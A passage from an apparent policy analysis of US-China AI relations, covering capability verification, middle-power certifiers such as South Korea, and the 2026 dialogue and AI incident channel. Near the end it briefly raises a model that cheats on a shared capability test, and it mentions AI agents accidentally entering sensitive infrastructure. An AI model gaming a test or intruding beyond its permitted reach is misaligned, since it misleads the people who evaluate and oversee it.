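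More information of this kind could make a deal much easier to reach. In the earlier example, the leader estimated that the follower was 1 to 10 months behind. Suppose evaluators trusted by both states confirmed that the follower's internal models were two to three months ahead of its released ones. The leader would then estimate that the follower was 4 to 8 months behind and had a 2 to 12 per cent chance of winning. It would make the generous offer if it thought the follower was more than about 41 per cent likely to be the stronger type, compared with 77 per cent before.

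Tran suggests that when great powers cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities, a middle power with technical skill and ties to both could certify them as a trusted third party. Tran's cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. Even developers only partly understand how advanced models work, so Tran expects certifiers to rely on audits and documented procedures, much as drug regulators approve medicines based on trial results without fully knowing why they work.

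The comparison with medicines is useful but incomplete, because a drug company has to test the product it plans to sell, whereas a state could show the certifier an old model and hide its best one. The certifier would also need to know about the state's chips. It would learn valuable secrets, which both rivals would have reason to steal.

### The US-China incident channel and dialogue

The United States and China began to talk about AI risks again in 2026, and at a summit in Beijing in May they agreed on a new round of safety talks. In July, former American officials argued that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, as Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Although this is a good reason for the United States to take part, it also gives Chinese officials good reason to say little.

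The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two leaders agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) put the next round in November.

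The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what would happen if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. In the earlier models' terms, the channel would reduce false alarms.

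A message through the channel would not prove that an attack was accidental, though, because a state that had attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. The message would be more credible if it arrived before the other side had noticed anything, or if it came with records of what the agents had done. A government might hesitate to share those records because they would reveal something about the agents' capability. The investor Stephen Wu points out that the channel's value also depends on who answers at each end and on how the two sides define an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

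In early November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Exchanging methods is safer than exchanging results, because a state can explain how it tests for hacking ability without revealing how well its own models did.

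Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. Neither side can easily check this promise about how the other will use its systems, since software that requires human approval in peacetime could stop requiring it in a war.

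The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that he had said at the same summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. Both statements may be sincere, since a deal between two leaders is not global regulation, but China can learn little from them about what limits the United States would accept.

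None of the results announced by then covered how capable either side's systems were, how fast it was developing them, or what it had kept unreleased. Chan doubts there will be an AI arms control treaty in the foreseeable future, but he thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident that the United States is ahead. That confidence is a fragile basis for a deal. Trump told CBS News that month that he did not mind guardrails but did not want to put the country in "a deep second position", so evidence that China was closer than he thought might make him less willing to accept limits.

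Bessent's exchange of testing methods may be the most useful part of the dialogue for a future agreement, because a deal based on results needs a shared test and the exchange could help the two governments settle on one. They would have to decide, for example, whether a model that cheats on it has passed. The leaders were next expected to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
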